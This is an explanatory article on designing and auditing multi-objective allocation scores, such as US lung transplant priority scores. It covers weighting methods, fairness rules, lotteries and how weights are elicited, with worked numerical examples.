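# Specifying and auditing multi-objective scores for AI allocation systems

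## What an allocation score is and what it must balance

An allocation score is a number that a computer calculates for each person who needs a scarce resource, and the person with the highest number gets the first offer. Transplant networks use such scores for organs, and many US homelessness agencies use them for housing. A score usually adds up points for several factors, such as how ill a patient is, how long the patient would live with a new organ, and how far the organ would have to travel. Deciding how many points each factor should earn requires both technical and moral judgment.

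Allocation scores exist because some resources are too scarce for everyone who needs them. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees organ transplantation in the United States, counts 109,817 people on the national waiting list, against a little over 49,000 transplants in 2025. Twelve people die each day waiting. Organs could be sold, but most societies have decided against organ markets (Iran's kidney market is an exception), so somebody has to write a rule for who receives them.

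In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets organ allocation policy. Federal law requires the government to provide for the network, whose duties include a national waiting list and a round-the-clock computer system for matching, according to HRSA's *Supporting Statement A* (2025). Volunteer committees of transplant professionals, patients and donor families draft the allocation policies, and the OPTN's board approves them. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), the network now has an elected board separate from its contractors, while the non-profit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) still runs the matching system under contract.

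Once a donor or their family has consented to donation, a regional organ procurement organisation enters the donor's details into the matching software. The software first removes every candidate ruled out by blood type, body size or another medical factor (UNOS, *How we match organs*), then ranks the rest. This ranked list is called the match run. Each organ has its own because distance and compatibility depend on the donor. The procurement organisation must offer the organ to candidates in the order listed. Giving it to anyone other than the next eligible candidate is called out-of-sequence allocation.

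### Ranking, admitting and assigning

Ranking people is only one way to allocate goods. In *Local Justice*, a review of the social theorist Jon Elster's book on how institutions ration goods, the economist Alvin Roth (1993) describes the book's distinction between selection, admission and placement. Selection ranks people and gives out the good from the top until none is left. Admission compares each person with a threshold and gives the good to all who pass. Placement matches people to units that differ from one another.

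Under a threshold, a person's result depends only on their own case, but more people may pass than the supply can cover. With a ranking, the supply goes to those at the top until it runs out, so each person's result also depends on everyone else. A patient can drop from first place to third overnight because two sicker patients joined the list.

An optimiser is a program that handles placement by searching for the best overall assignment of all the people to all the units. Suppose a housing agency has one flat with a support worker and one without. Ward has a 90% chance of still being housed in a year with support and 80% without it. For Ellis, the figures are 80% and 30%. If the agency ranks people by their best likely outcome, Ward comes first and takes the supported flat, Ellis takes the other, and the expected number still housed after a year is 1.2. If they swap flats, it is 1.6. Das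 (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, makes the general point that prioritising those who will end up best off is not the same as maximising total welfare when there are several kinds of help.

Researchers seem to favour optimisers. Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues (2023), in *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources*, reviewed 75 papers that applied algorithms to healthcare, disasters, transplantation, homelessness and welfare, and found that at least 60% of them optimised the whole allocation instead of ranking individuals. One advantage of a score, though, is that Ward could follow it. An optimiser's decision would be harder to explain to Ward if it gave the better flat to someone else because of how badly that person would do in the worse one.

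### The principles that compete

Elster calls the ethics of such decisions local justice, meaning the principles by which particular institutions, such as transplant teams, draft boards and admissions offices, share out scarce goods and burdens. Das puts three of these principles into a common form. Let w₀ be how well a person would do without the resource and w₁ how well they would do with it.

- Greatest need: give it to the person with the lowest w₀. Most US homelessness services work roughly this way.
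- Best final outcome: give it to the person with the highest w₁, as a selective school does when it admits the most gifted children, whether or not it adds much to them.
- Greatest benefit: give it to the person with the largest w₁ − w₀, which is the treatment effect. Battlefield triage passes over both those who will recover anyway and those whom nobody can save.

Suppose two patients, Marsh and Ortiz, need the same pair of lungs. Marsh has a 10% chance of surviving the year without a transplant and 30% with one. Ortiz has a 50% chance without and 95% with. Marsh ranks first by need. Ortiz ranks first by benefit, with a gain of 45 percentage points to Marsh's 20, and also by best final outcome. If only Ortiz's chance without the transplant were different, at 80%, the gain would shrink to 15 points. Marsh would then rank first by benefit, while Ortiz would still rank first by best final outcome.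 Elster thought that need and benefit often agree in practice. In the passages by him quoted in *Jon Elster und das Problem lokaler Gerechtigkeit* (Pies and Viebranz, 2007), the two conflict when the worst off are too badly off to gain much.

An allocation score must settle how much need should count. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, reject the sickest-first rule outright because it ignores how patients will do after treatment and ranks them only by how sick they are today. A person with a slowly progressing liver disease may eventually be worse off than someone who is acutely ill now, and treating the acutely ill person first assumes that another liver will turn up later. That objection is strong for organs, which are always scarce, and much weaker for an emergency room on an ordinary night. Das gives a reason to favor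 the sickest: people who live under a rule that passes over the dying may come to feel that they too could be abandoned. This is a reason to accept a loss in total outcomes, though it doesn't show that there is no loss.

Equal chance is a different sort of principle because it does not compare patients. A lottery is hard to corrupt and needs little information. But it gives someone who would gain forty years the same chance as someone who would gain four months, so Persad and colleagues would use it only alongside other principles. They are more critical of first come, first served, which favours people who hear early, travel fast and are able to wait, despite appearing equal.

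Another objective is low cost, which concerns the system more than the patient. The word "efficiency" can obscure this objective. In Elster's example of kidney allocation, "efficient" could mean three things, each of which selects different people: the lowest chance of rejection, the most years of life off dialysis (which favours the young), or the cheapest treatment overall (which favours those who can return to a paid job).

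Hardly any institution relies on one principle. Elster called mixed principles "the virtually exceptionless rule in local justice", and US law requires a mixture for organs. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project* (Alcorn, 2020), a paper for the OPTN's lung committee, lists the federal requirements: policies must make the best use of organs, avoid waste and futile transplants, promote patients' access and keep placement efficient. They may depend on where a patient lives only as far as those other aims require. Each of these is an objective, an outcome that the allocating body wants, and a score lets the body pursue several of them with one list.

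### A score for three patients

Marsh and Ortiz now have a rival, Quinn, who is nine. The score has three attributes: urgency, proximity and child status. Each attribute needs a rating scale, a function that turns a patient's raw value into a number, here between 0 and 1. The urgency rating is the patient's risk of dying within a year without a transplant. The proximity rating falls in a straight line from 1 at the donor's hospital to 0 at 1,000 miles. The child status rating is 1 for a child and 0 for an adult.

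| Patient | Risk of death → rating | Distance → rating | Child → rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | 90% → 0.9 | 800 miles → 0.2 | no → 0 |
| Ortiz | 50% → 0.5 | 100 miles → 0.9 | no → 0 |
| Quinn | 40% → 0.4 | 500 miles → 0.5 | yes → 1 |

An attribute's weight is the most points it can contribute, as *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (Larkin and White, 2022) explains for the planned kidney score. The composite score is the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by its weight. With weights of 70 for urgency, 15 for proximity and 15 for child status, Marsh gets 0.9 × 70 + 0.2 × 15 + 0 × 15 = 66 points.

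| Weights (urgency / proximity / child) | Marsh | Ortiz | Quinn | First offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 15 / 15 | 66 | 48.5 | 50.5 | Marsh |
| 40 / 45 / 15 | 45 | 60.5 | 53.5 | Ortiz |
| 50 / 15 / 35 | 48 | 38.5 | 62.5 | Quinn |

The patients are the same in every row. Starting from the first row, moving eleven points from urgency to child status is enough to put Quinn ahead of Marsh. The real lung score is built the same way but has more attributes. In May 2026 the OPTN raised the weight on placement efficiency, its name for proximity, from 10% to 15% and reduced all the other weights in proportion. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) sets out the change.

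Choosing rating scales can require value judgements as well as data, although Alcorn says this only of the weights and holds that clinical and operational data can settle the scales. If the second row's weights stay the same but the proximity scale gives full marks to anyone within 1,000 miles, Marsh has 81 points, Quinn 76 and Ortiz 65, so Marsh is first again. Proximity still has a nominal weight of 45, but its effective weight, the difference it makes to the ranking in practice, is zero because all three patients get the same rating. Alcorn also asks, in the glossary, whether a patient with twice the medical score should get twice the priority, and data alone can't answer that either.

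Two of the three attributes are also proxies, meaning that they stand in for what matters. Nobody can observe whether Marsh will die next year, so the score uses a predicted risk. Distance stands in for the cost of transport and perhaps for damage to the organ on the way. Alcorn reports that the lung committee looked into such damage and found that the recipient's survival had a statistically significant relationship with the total time the lung spent without blood supply, but not with distance. The committee left travel-related damage out of the score. As Alcorn partly concedes, the data may understate the harm of long journeys, because transplant programmes refuse organs when they expect a harmful delay, and the worst cases are therefore missing from the records.

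To compare the three sets of weights as policies, suppose we simulate one year under each. The first set gives 100 deaths on the waiting list and an average journey of 400 miles, the second gives 130 deaths and 150 miles, and the third gives 110 deaths and 420 miles. If deaths and miles are the only objectives, the third set is a dominated policy because the first beats it on both. The other two lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. If we add transplants for children as a third objective, the third set may well return to the frontier. Whether a policy is dominated therefore depends on the list of objectives, and leaving one out can make a reasonable policy look wasteful.

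### Where machine learning enters

Machine learning can supply the predictions inside a score. The lung score already uses statistical predictions of survival over one year on the waiting list and over five years after a transplant. Predicting benefit is harder than predicting need, because each patient either gets the organ or doesn't, and the other outcome stays unknown. Das adds that some groups have rarely received certain services, so a model has little data to learn from about those groups.

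Software can help find the weights. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* describes a method in which a committee first chooses the outcomes it wants, such as the fewest deaths on the waiting list with no loss of placement efficiency and no wider gap between blood types. An optimisation program then searches for weights that deliver those outcomes, and a separate simulation checks them for side effects. Another approach is to learn the weights from people's judgements about which patients should come first. Das is wary of copying human judgement uncritically and recalls the Seattle committee that rationed dialysis in the 1960s and relied heavily on patients' economic status.

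A model can also make the choice itself. Esnaashari and colleagues describe a neural network that ranks liver patients by predicted survival after transplant and a programme in Togo that used patterns in mobile phone data to pick out the poorest people for cash payments during the Covid-19 pandemic. Systems like these may have no table of weights to argue over.

That matters for an audit, a systematic check by the operator or an outsider of how a system affects each objective and each group. Anyone with the table above can recompute Quinn's 50.5 points and see that she lost 7.5 for distance. With a learned ranking, an auditor may have to infer how it works from many decisions. Designers don't reliably do such checks themselves, at least in research. Esnaashari and colleagues reviewed 75 papers and found that only about a third considered ethical issues in choosing their goal, and very few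 paid attention to bias.

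## How several objectives are combined into one ranking

An agency can combine several aims into one ranking by adding up points, as in the score for Marsh, Ortiz and Quinn. It can also sort people into strict tiers, guarantee each group a minimum, maximise a formula that favours the worse off, or decide close cases by lottery. The choice of method can change who comes first, even when everyone agrees on the aims.

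### Adding up points

The composite score is a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each attribute has a weight w and a rating r. A higher rating on one attribute can therefore make up for a lower rating on any other, at a fixed rate. If urgency is worth up to 70 points and proximity up to 15, a tenth of the urgency scale offsets almost half of the proximity scale, whether the patient is dying or fairly well.

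A weighted sum can also fail to rank a compromise first under any weights, even when no other option dominates it. Suppose a transplant network serves a northern and a southern region and has three possible policies. Policy A saves ten extra lives a year in the north and none in the south, policy B does the reverse, and policy C saves four in each. Neither A nor B dominates C, because A saves fewer lives in the south and B saves fewer in the north. If northern lives have weight w and southern lives have weight 1 − w, A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C always scores 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so A or B always scores at least 5. C therefore never ranks first, and a committee could try every pair of weights without learning that C was an option.

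On a graph with northern lives on one axis and southern lives on the other, C lies on the inner side of the straight line from A to B. A weighted sum can rank a policy first only if it lies on the outer edge. C would have to save five lives in each region to reach that edge.

C saves eight lives and the others save ten, so anyone who cares only about the total should be content to lose C, but anyone who thinks it wrong to leave a region with nothing should object. The network might also alternate, running A one year and B the next, which saves an average of five lives per region per year and beats C. The blind spot therefore matters most when people care about the distribution and the agency can't alternate.

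### Strict tiers

Under strict tiers, the first attribute settles the order and the second only breaks ties. US lung allocation worked largely like this until 2023. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, describe six distance zones around the donor's hospital, the nearest of which reached 250 nautical miles. Age and blood type divided the zones into 36 classes in a fixed order. Medical priority, measured by the older Lung Allocation Score (LAS), counted only within a class. The LAS ran from 0 to 100 and gave survival without a transplant twice the weight of survival with one.

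Suppose two adults have the donor's blood type. One has an LAS of 50 and is 200 nautical miles away. The other has an LAS of 90, which means a high risk of death, and is 251 nautical miles away. The distance tiers put the first patient ahead, and would do so however ill the second became. Stewart and colleagues fitted a points formula to about 6,500 rankings from 2018. Their formula reverses the order, giving the sicker patient 2.85 points and the nearer one 1.61.

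The same formula gives a rough idea of how much weight the tiers gave distance. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, the briefing that put the new score to the OPTN's board, report that proximity made up 81% of the implied score for adult donors, medical priority 10%, blood type 5% and age 4%. But the 81% comes from multiplying the points lost per nautical mile by the longest distance in the data, 4,415 nautical miles, and hardly any lungs travel beyond 1,000. If we count only the first 1,000, the same coefficients give proximity a little under half of the implied score, which is still several times its share of the new score.

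Tiers make sense for criteria that nobody wants to trade off against others, such as medical compatibility, which the matching software checks first. No degree of urgency should override incompatibility, but urgency can reasonably outweigh a two-mile difference in distance.

### Guaranteed minimums

A constraint sets a minimum, or floor, for one objective and lets the agency maximise another among the policies that meet it. In the example with two regions, the rule "save the most lives, but at least three in each region" selects C, which no set of weights could do. A floor of five selects nothing, because none of the three policies reaches it in both regions. Floors also abruptly change how much a life counts. If the south is one life short of the floor, saving one more person there outweighs saving any number in the north, but once the floor is met, a southern life counts the same as any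 other.

Constraints and points can be used together. *Fairness, Efficiency, and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation*, by the operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis, describes a method for finding a point system that approximately maximises the years of life gained from transplants while meeting a given list of fairness constraints. Using the criteria and constraints of a system that US policy makers had recently proposed, they found points that gained 8% more life-years in simulation than the proposed system. Relaxing some of the constraints raised the gain by as much as 30%. A fairness constraint can therefore reduce the life-years gained, and the size of that reduction has to be calculated.

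Participants may also need a floor before they will cooperate. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models regions that merge their waiting lists. Patients and organs arrive at random, patients die or leave if they wait too long, and an organ is wasted if no compatible patient is waiting. Merging saves organs that would have been wasted locally, so every region could gain. But a list that ranks patients purely by medical value may take more organs from a well-supplied region than it gives back, leaving that region worse off than it would be alone.

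Okada's remedy is to maximise total benefit on condition that no region ends up worse off than it would be alone. The solution is usually a mixture of several priority lists, which Okada shows how to approximate with one list and a lottery that sets each patient's tier at registration. The result relies on a single type of organ, equal odds of compatibility for everyone and, for most of the analysis, equal rates of leaving the list. Okada notes that real transplantation satisfies none of these conditions exactly. The gain from rescued organs, however, doesn't depend on them.

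### Welfare functions

Economists often combine people's outcomes with a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's benefits into one number. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, set out several families. The best known is the weighted power mean:

M = (Σ wᵢuᵢ^q)^(1/q)

Here uᵢ is person i's benefit, the wᵢ are welfare weights that add up to 1, and q, which is at most 1, sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. At q = 1, the formula gives the ordinary weighted average, which is the utilitarian rule. As q approaches 0, it becomes the product of the benefits, each raised to the power of its weight, which is the Nash rule. As q approaches minus infinity, only the smallest benefit counts, which is the maximin rule.

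With equal weights on the two regions, the utilitarian rule scores A and B at 5 each and C at 4. Nash and maximin both score A and B at zero and C at 4, so C wins under either rule. C overtakes A and B once q falls below about 0.76, so even a moderate dislike of inequality is enough to change the ranking.

A weighted sum can have the same effect if it uses a curved rating scale. If the network adds the square roots of the lives saved, A and B score 3.2 and C scores 4. The square root favours balanced outcomes, as does any curve that flattens towards the top. A curve that steepens favours extreme outcomes.

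Most people on a waiting list get nothing on any given day. The Nash product is zero if anyone's benefit is zero, so every way of allocating a single organ gets the same score. Pardeshi and colleagues therefore apply the formula to expected benefits, meaning each person's chance of getting the resource multiplied by their gain from it. Suppose one organ is available, and Reyes would gain eight years from it and Holt would gain two.

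| Rule | Reyes's chance | Expected years, Reyes | Expected years, Holt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Nash | 50% | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Maximin | 20% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Maximin gives Holt the better chance because Holt would gain less from the organ. This looks perverse because u measures only what the organ adds and so treats both patients as equally badly off without it. If Reyes were young and dying and Holt were old and stable, a maximin rule applied to whole lifetimes might well choose Reyes. A committee has to decide what u should measure before it argues about q.

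The Kolm and Gini families treat inequality differently from the power mean. Under the power mean, doubling everyone's benefit doubles welfare, whereas under the Kolm family, named after the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, giving everyone one more year raises welfare by exactly one year. The Gini family weights benefits by rank, with the largest weight on whoever is worst off. With a weight of 0.7 on the worse-off region and 0.3 on the other, A and B each score 3 and C scores 4.

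### The price of fairness

How much total benefit does a fair rule give up? Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness* (2011), define the price as a proportion:

price of fairness = (largest possible total − total under the fair rule) / largest possible total

For Reyes and Holt, the Nash rule has a price of (8 − 5)/8, or 37.5%.

Bertsimas and colleagues bounded the price of fairness for n people under two rules. Proportional fairness extends the Nash rule to any number of people. Max-min fairness first raises the lowest benefit as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. If everyone has the same maximum possible benefit, the price is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness and 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness.

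| People | Proportional fairness, at most | Max-min fairness, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 25% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 81% | 96.1% |

The 11.1% loss can occur when two households share a support budget. Full support is worth 1 to each household, but it costs half the budget for the first and the whole budget for the second. The total is largest, at 1.5, when the first household gets full support and the second gets half. Max-min fairness gives each household two-thirds of full support, for a total of 1.33, which is one-ninth less. The bound for proportional fairness is exact only when the number of people is a perfect square. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) lowers it to 6.7% for two people.

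These figures are reassuring for two or three parties but nearly useless for a national waiting list, where the worst case is close to a total loss. They are upper limits, and the loss in a real system may be far smaller.

The 8.6% ceiling has two further conditions, and organ allocation can break both. The first is that everyone's maximum benefit is equal. Reyes could gain eight years and Holt only two, so the ceiling doesn't apply to them, and the actual price of fairness was more than four times as high. Bertsimas and colleagues have a looser bound for unequal maximum benefits, which here allows up to 47%. Rescaling everyone's maximum benefit to 1 would restore the condition, but *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* points out that this isn't legitimate when benefits are in units we want to compare between people, such as years of life. The price of fairness can be highest when one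 person could gain a great deal and everyone else very little.

The other condition is convexity, which means that the agency can achieve any mixture of two outcomes that it can achieve separately. A choice between only A, B and C is not convex. Choosing C saves eight lives instead of ten, a loss of 20%, which is well above the ceiling for two parties. Bertsimas and colleagues show that without convexity the loss can be arbitrarily close to 100%, even for two people. If C saved a tenth of a life per region instead of four, max-min fairness would still choose it. A lottery restores convexity, at least for expected benefits, because tossing a coin between A and B saves an expected five lives in each region without reducing the total.

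### Lotteries among close claims

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, make a moral case for lotteries. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a fairness-based reason why someone is owed a good. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, flipping a fair coin respects both claims. Broome thought it implausible that a patient whose claim is only slightly weaker should have no chance at all. He proposed a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance of winning a draw is the strength of their claim divided by the total strength of all the claims. Draws continue among those left until the resource runs out.

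Suppose two patients' claims to a kidney are measured by their chances of surviving with it, which are 51% and 49%. A ranking always gives the kidney to the first patient. The weighted lottery gives the second patient a 49% chance of receiving it, which lowers the recipient's expected chance of survival from 51% to just over 50%.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can also produce great unfairness. Jain and colleagues adapt his point to patients with survival chances of 99% and 1%. Once in a hundred draws, the second patient wins and the first loses a near-certain recovery. Because this result is so rare, the lottery lowers average survival by just under one percentage point, the same as before. Hooker's objection must therefore be that the 1% claim is too weak to deserve a place in the lottery against such a strong rival claim, not that average survival falls.

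Jain and colleagues accept this and suggest a partial lottery. People with the strongest claims get the resource outright, those with the weakest get nothing, and a lottery decides among those near the cut-off. They tested it on Swiss records of unemployed people, with a model that predicted who would still be out of work after a year. There were places for a quarter of the people. When the places went to the quarter with the highest predicted risk, the choice was accurate 63% of the time on average, compared with the 44% of everyone in the data who stayed unemployed that long. In the partial lottery, the top eighth got places outright and the next quarter drew lots for the remaining places. Accuracy fell by only 0.8%, even though the lottery decided half the places.

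The loss was small because the model could barely distinguish between those people. In a second test, Jain and colleagues used that uncertainty to allocate places, retraining the model 11 times on random halves of the data. People whom every version put in the top quarter got a place, and the others entered a lottery weighted by how many versions had picked them. With one type of model, the lottery filled about a third of the places, and accuracy fell from 64.3% to 64.1%.

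Lotteries may also help people whom every decision-maker would otherwise reject. If several employers or hospitals use similar scores, the same person can narrowly miss out at all of them. In one simulation with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery lowered expected benefit by 2% and reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%.

I doubt that the Swiss result applies directly to organs. Jain and colleagues found that lotteries worsen the allocation more as the resource gets scarcer, and they were giving places to one person in four. Each match run that Stewart and colleagues studied had about 400 candidates for an adult donor's lungs. A draw among the top few candidates, when their scores are a fraction of a point apart, might still make the allocation only slightly worse. Jain and colleagues also exclude some decisions from lotteries, such as criminal verdicts,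 because each defendant is judged separately and nobody is competing for a scarce good.

### The lung score of 2023

When the OPTN abolished the tiers in 2023, it chose a weighted sum. OPTN lists the attributes and weights that applied until May 2026.

| Group of attributes | Maximum points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 25 | Low expected survival over one year without a transplant |
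| Post-transplant outcomes | 25 | High expected survival over five years with one |
| Candidate biology | 15 | Blood type, immune sensitisation and height that rule out many donors (5 each) |
| Patient access | 25 | Joining the list before age 18 (20), having donated an organ (5) |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | Short distance, for travel costs (5) and for other practical reasons (5) |

The 10% for distance gave the least variation in transplant rates between regions, according to the Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021).

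The survival points start from a prediction for each day. HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* takes a standard curve that gives the chance of still being alive on each day, and raises it to a power that depends on the patient's age, diagnosis, oxygen needs and other facts. For a 51-year-old with emphysema in the guide, the power is about 3.06. On a day when the standard patient has a 90% chance of being alive, this patient has 0.9 to the power 3.06, or 72%. Adding up the daily chances over a year gives the expected number of days alive without a transplant, which the policy calls WLAUC. A similar sum over the 1,826 days after a transplant gives PTAUC. The points are then:

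waiting-list points = 25 × (25^(1 − WLAUC/365) − 1)/24

post-transplant points = 25 × PTAUC/1,826

The first formula is a steep curve. A patient with 330 expected days of survival gets 0.4 points, one with half the year gets 4.2, and one with 30 days gets 18.9. HRSA explains that the curve magnifies differences among the most urgent patients because they may not live long enough to get another offer. The second formula is a straight line, so each extra month of expected survival earns the same 0.4 points.

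To see who gains, take three adults who are alike in everything else. The last column replaces the curve with a straight line.

| Patient | Days without transplant | Days with transplant | Survival points | If both scales were straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | 30 | 900 | 31.3 | 35.3 |
| Byrne | 200 | 1,500 | 24.0 | 31.8 |
| Costa | 330 | 1,700 | 23.7 | 25.7 |

Abbott ranks first with either a straight line or the curve, but the curve more than doubles Abbott's lead over Byrne, who loses the most from it. Without a transplant, Byrne would live for only a little over half of the coming year on average. Yet the curve puts Byrne just 0.3 points above Costa, who is fairly stable, compared with 6.2 points under a straight line. Because the curve steepens towards the top, it favours the sickest patients, and those in the middle have to get much sicker before it helps them.

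The two formulas also imply an exchange rate between survival on the waiting list and survival after the transplant. For patients near the stable end, losing a month of expected survival on the waiting list adds about as many points as gaining a month after the transplant. A drop from 60 to 30 days on the waiting list adds 4.6 points, about as many as eleven more months of expected survival after the transplant. The score therefore counts months about equally for stable patients but is close to a sickest-first rule for dying ones.

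### Nominal and effective weight

Waiting-list survival (urgency) and post-transplant survival have equal nominal weights, but their effective weights can differ. At the 2023 weights, the three invented candidates in HRSA's guide would get 1.9, 0.2 and 3.4 points for urgency and 18.6, 22.6 and 17.4 for post-transplant survival. All three get at least 17.4 points for post-transplant survival, and those shared points don't affect the order. The order depends on the differences between candidates, which are as large as 3.2 points for urgency and 5.2 for post-transplant survival.

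Two of these candidates get 20 points each for being under 18, and the third gets none. So among these three, an attribute with a nominal weight of 20 outweighs two attributes with nominal weights of 25 combined. In a match run with only adults, the age attribute would have no effect. An adult would need an expected survival of about 24 days to earn 20 points from urgency.

The biology points also go mostly to the patients who are hardest to match. A patient whose immune system rules out half of all donors gets less than half a point out of 5, while a patient whose immune system rules out 90% gets 3.1. The reasoning is that a patient who loses 99% of donors has only one in a hundred left, compared with one in two for a patient who loses half.

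The nominal weight was especially misleading for distance. Miller and Alcorn had complained that under the tiers a very urgent patient 251 nautical miles away could not pass a patient at 249 with a better blood-type match. Under the 2023 formulas, those two miles changed the score by less than three-thousandths of a point. A hospital 1,000 nautical miles away lost only 2.8 of the 10 points for distance compared with the donor's own hospital. The other 7.2 points were lost only beyond that distance, where lungs rarely go.

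## How the weights are chosen

A committee can choose weights by asking people how much each attribute matters and turning the answers into numbers. It can also decide which outcomes it wants and have a computer search for weights that produce them. The OPTN did both for the lung score. It relied largely on surveys and discussion to decide how much to favour children and hard-to-match patients. It then used simulations to help set the weight on distance and the balance between survival before and after a transplant.

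### Comparing attributes

The OPTN surveyed people using the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a method the mathematician Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book. Respondents compare two attributes at a time and rate how much more important one is, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (absolutely more important). Suppose a nurse named Imani compares the three attributes in the score for Marsh, Ortiz and Quinn. She rates urgency as three times as important as child status, child status as three times as important as proximity, and urgency as five times as important as proximity.

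Each row below lists one attribute's ratios to all three attributes, including itself. The cube root of the product of these ratios is their geometric mean. Each attribute's weight is its geometric mean divided by the sum of the three means.

| Attribute | vs urgency | vs child status | vs proximity | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 64% |
| Child status | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 26% |
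| Proximity | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 10% |

Imani's answers are slightly inconsistent, because three times three is nine and she said five. The calculation splits the difference. (Saaty's own version uses a matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives identical weights when there are only three attributes.)

With these weights, Marsh gets 59.4 points and Quinn 56.5, so Marsh gets the first offer of the lungs. If Imani had rated urgency as twice as important as child status instead of three times, a difference of one step on the nine-point scale, Quinn would have led by 59.6 to 54.5 and received the first offer instead.

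Analysts usually combine several people's answers with a geometric mean, as *Ranking Decision-Making Criteria for Early Adoption of Innovative Surgical Technologies* did for 33 experts. If one person rates urgency nine times as important as proximity and another rates it one-ninth as important, the geometric mean is 1. An ordinary average would be about 4.6 in favour of whichever attribute the question named first. The geometric mean doesn't depend on that order, but here it gives the two attributes equal weight, which neither person believes is right.

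The OPTN ran its lung exercise during public comment, from 4 August to 1 October 2020 (OPTN, 2020). The exercise covered six attributes, so comparing every pair takes 15 questions. One of the OPTN's AHP exercises drew hundreds of people from the transplant community, according to a conference abstract by Alcorn. They were volunteers who already followed transplant policy, so their answers may not match those of the wider public.

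The lung committee also took the exercise. It compared its answers with the community's and with Stewart and colleagues' estimates of the weights implied by the old tiers. Under the tiers, being 143 nautical miles closer to the donor was worth about as much as 25 extra points on the old 100-point urgency scale. According to OPTN's *Lung Meeting Summary* (2020), the committee saw a large gap between that emphasis on distance and the priority that the AHP results suggested. Its members discussed their differences and planned to retake the exercise two days later. Unlike averaging, discussion lets people hear why others disagree, and they may change their minds as a result.

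Adding respondents does not fix one weakness of AHP. People can't sensibly say whether urgency matters more than distance without knowing which differences are being compared, since a month of expected survival might outweigh 50 miles but not 3,000. The rating scale determines how much of a criterion's weight each difference receives, and respondents may not have that scale in mind. In the 2023 lung score, most of the 10 points for distance applied only to journeys that lungs rarely make, so a respondent who thought distance deserved a tenth of the score would have got much less than that in practice.

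### Comparing patients

People may find it easier to choose between patients than between attributes. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used choices between patients to set priorities in kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They first asked people which characteristics could fairly affect priority. They then showed respondents pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits and other health problems, and asked who should get the kidney.

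The Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into priority weights. Under the model, each type of patient has a weight s, and respondents choose type i over type j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). If 75% of people choose a light drinker over an otherwise identical heavy drinker, the light drinker's weight is three times the heavy drinker's.

The model treats disagreement between people as a sign that the claims are close, which can mislead. A 75–25 split might arise because everyone leans moderately towards the light drinker, or because half the respondents always choose the light drinker while the other half think drinking is irrelevant and in effect choose at random. The weights are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether any respondents object to counting drinking at all.

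Freedman and colleagues used the weights only to choose among sets of swaps that already gave the most transplants possible. In their simulations, the order of the weights affected who received a kidney, but the exact values hardly mattered. A composite score is more sensitive to the exact values because any attribute can outweigh the others.

### Comparing policies

Respondents can also choose between the results of whole policies. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Be Fair*, consider a public defender's office that pays for rides to court for its clients, who can be jailed for missing a hearing. If the office funds the rides that prevent the most missed hearings per dollar, it favours clients who live near the courthouse. Using records from Santa Clara County, California, and assuming a budget of $50,000, the researchers estimated that this rule would spend $6.86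 per white client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client.

They then surveyed 297 Americans about an invented county with 5,000 Black and 5,000 white clients, where Black clients live further from court on average. Each respondent chose among five policies on the Pareto frontier. A large majority gave up some court appearances to spend more on Black clients. On average, both Democrats and Republicans chose close to equal spending, but people within each party disagreed widely.

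To turn a choice into a formula, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose a utility function that rewards good outcomes and subtracts a penalty for differences between groups. In its simplest form, it is:

utility = extra appearances − λ × spending gap in dollars

An analyst tries different values of λ until the formula gives the highest score to the policy that the person picked. Suppose one policy gives 900 extra appearances with a $6 gap, and another gives 850 with a $2 gap. The second policy has 50 fewer appearances but a gap that is $4 smaller, so it scores higher if λ is above 12.5 appearances per dollar. If the person picks the second policy, the analyst can therefore narrow λ to values above 12.5.

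The survey doesn't determine whose λ the office should use. If half the respondents want the most appearances and half want to spend far more on Black clients, the average may be equal spending, which nobody chose. The office could use the median choice instead. If each respondent likes a policy less the further it is from their favourite, a majority would prefer the median to any alternative. Either way, respondents know what they are giving up, which is a clear advantage over AHP.

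### Working back from outcomes

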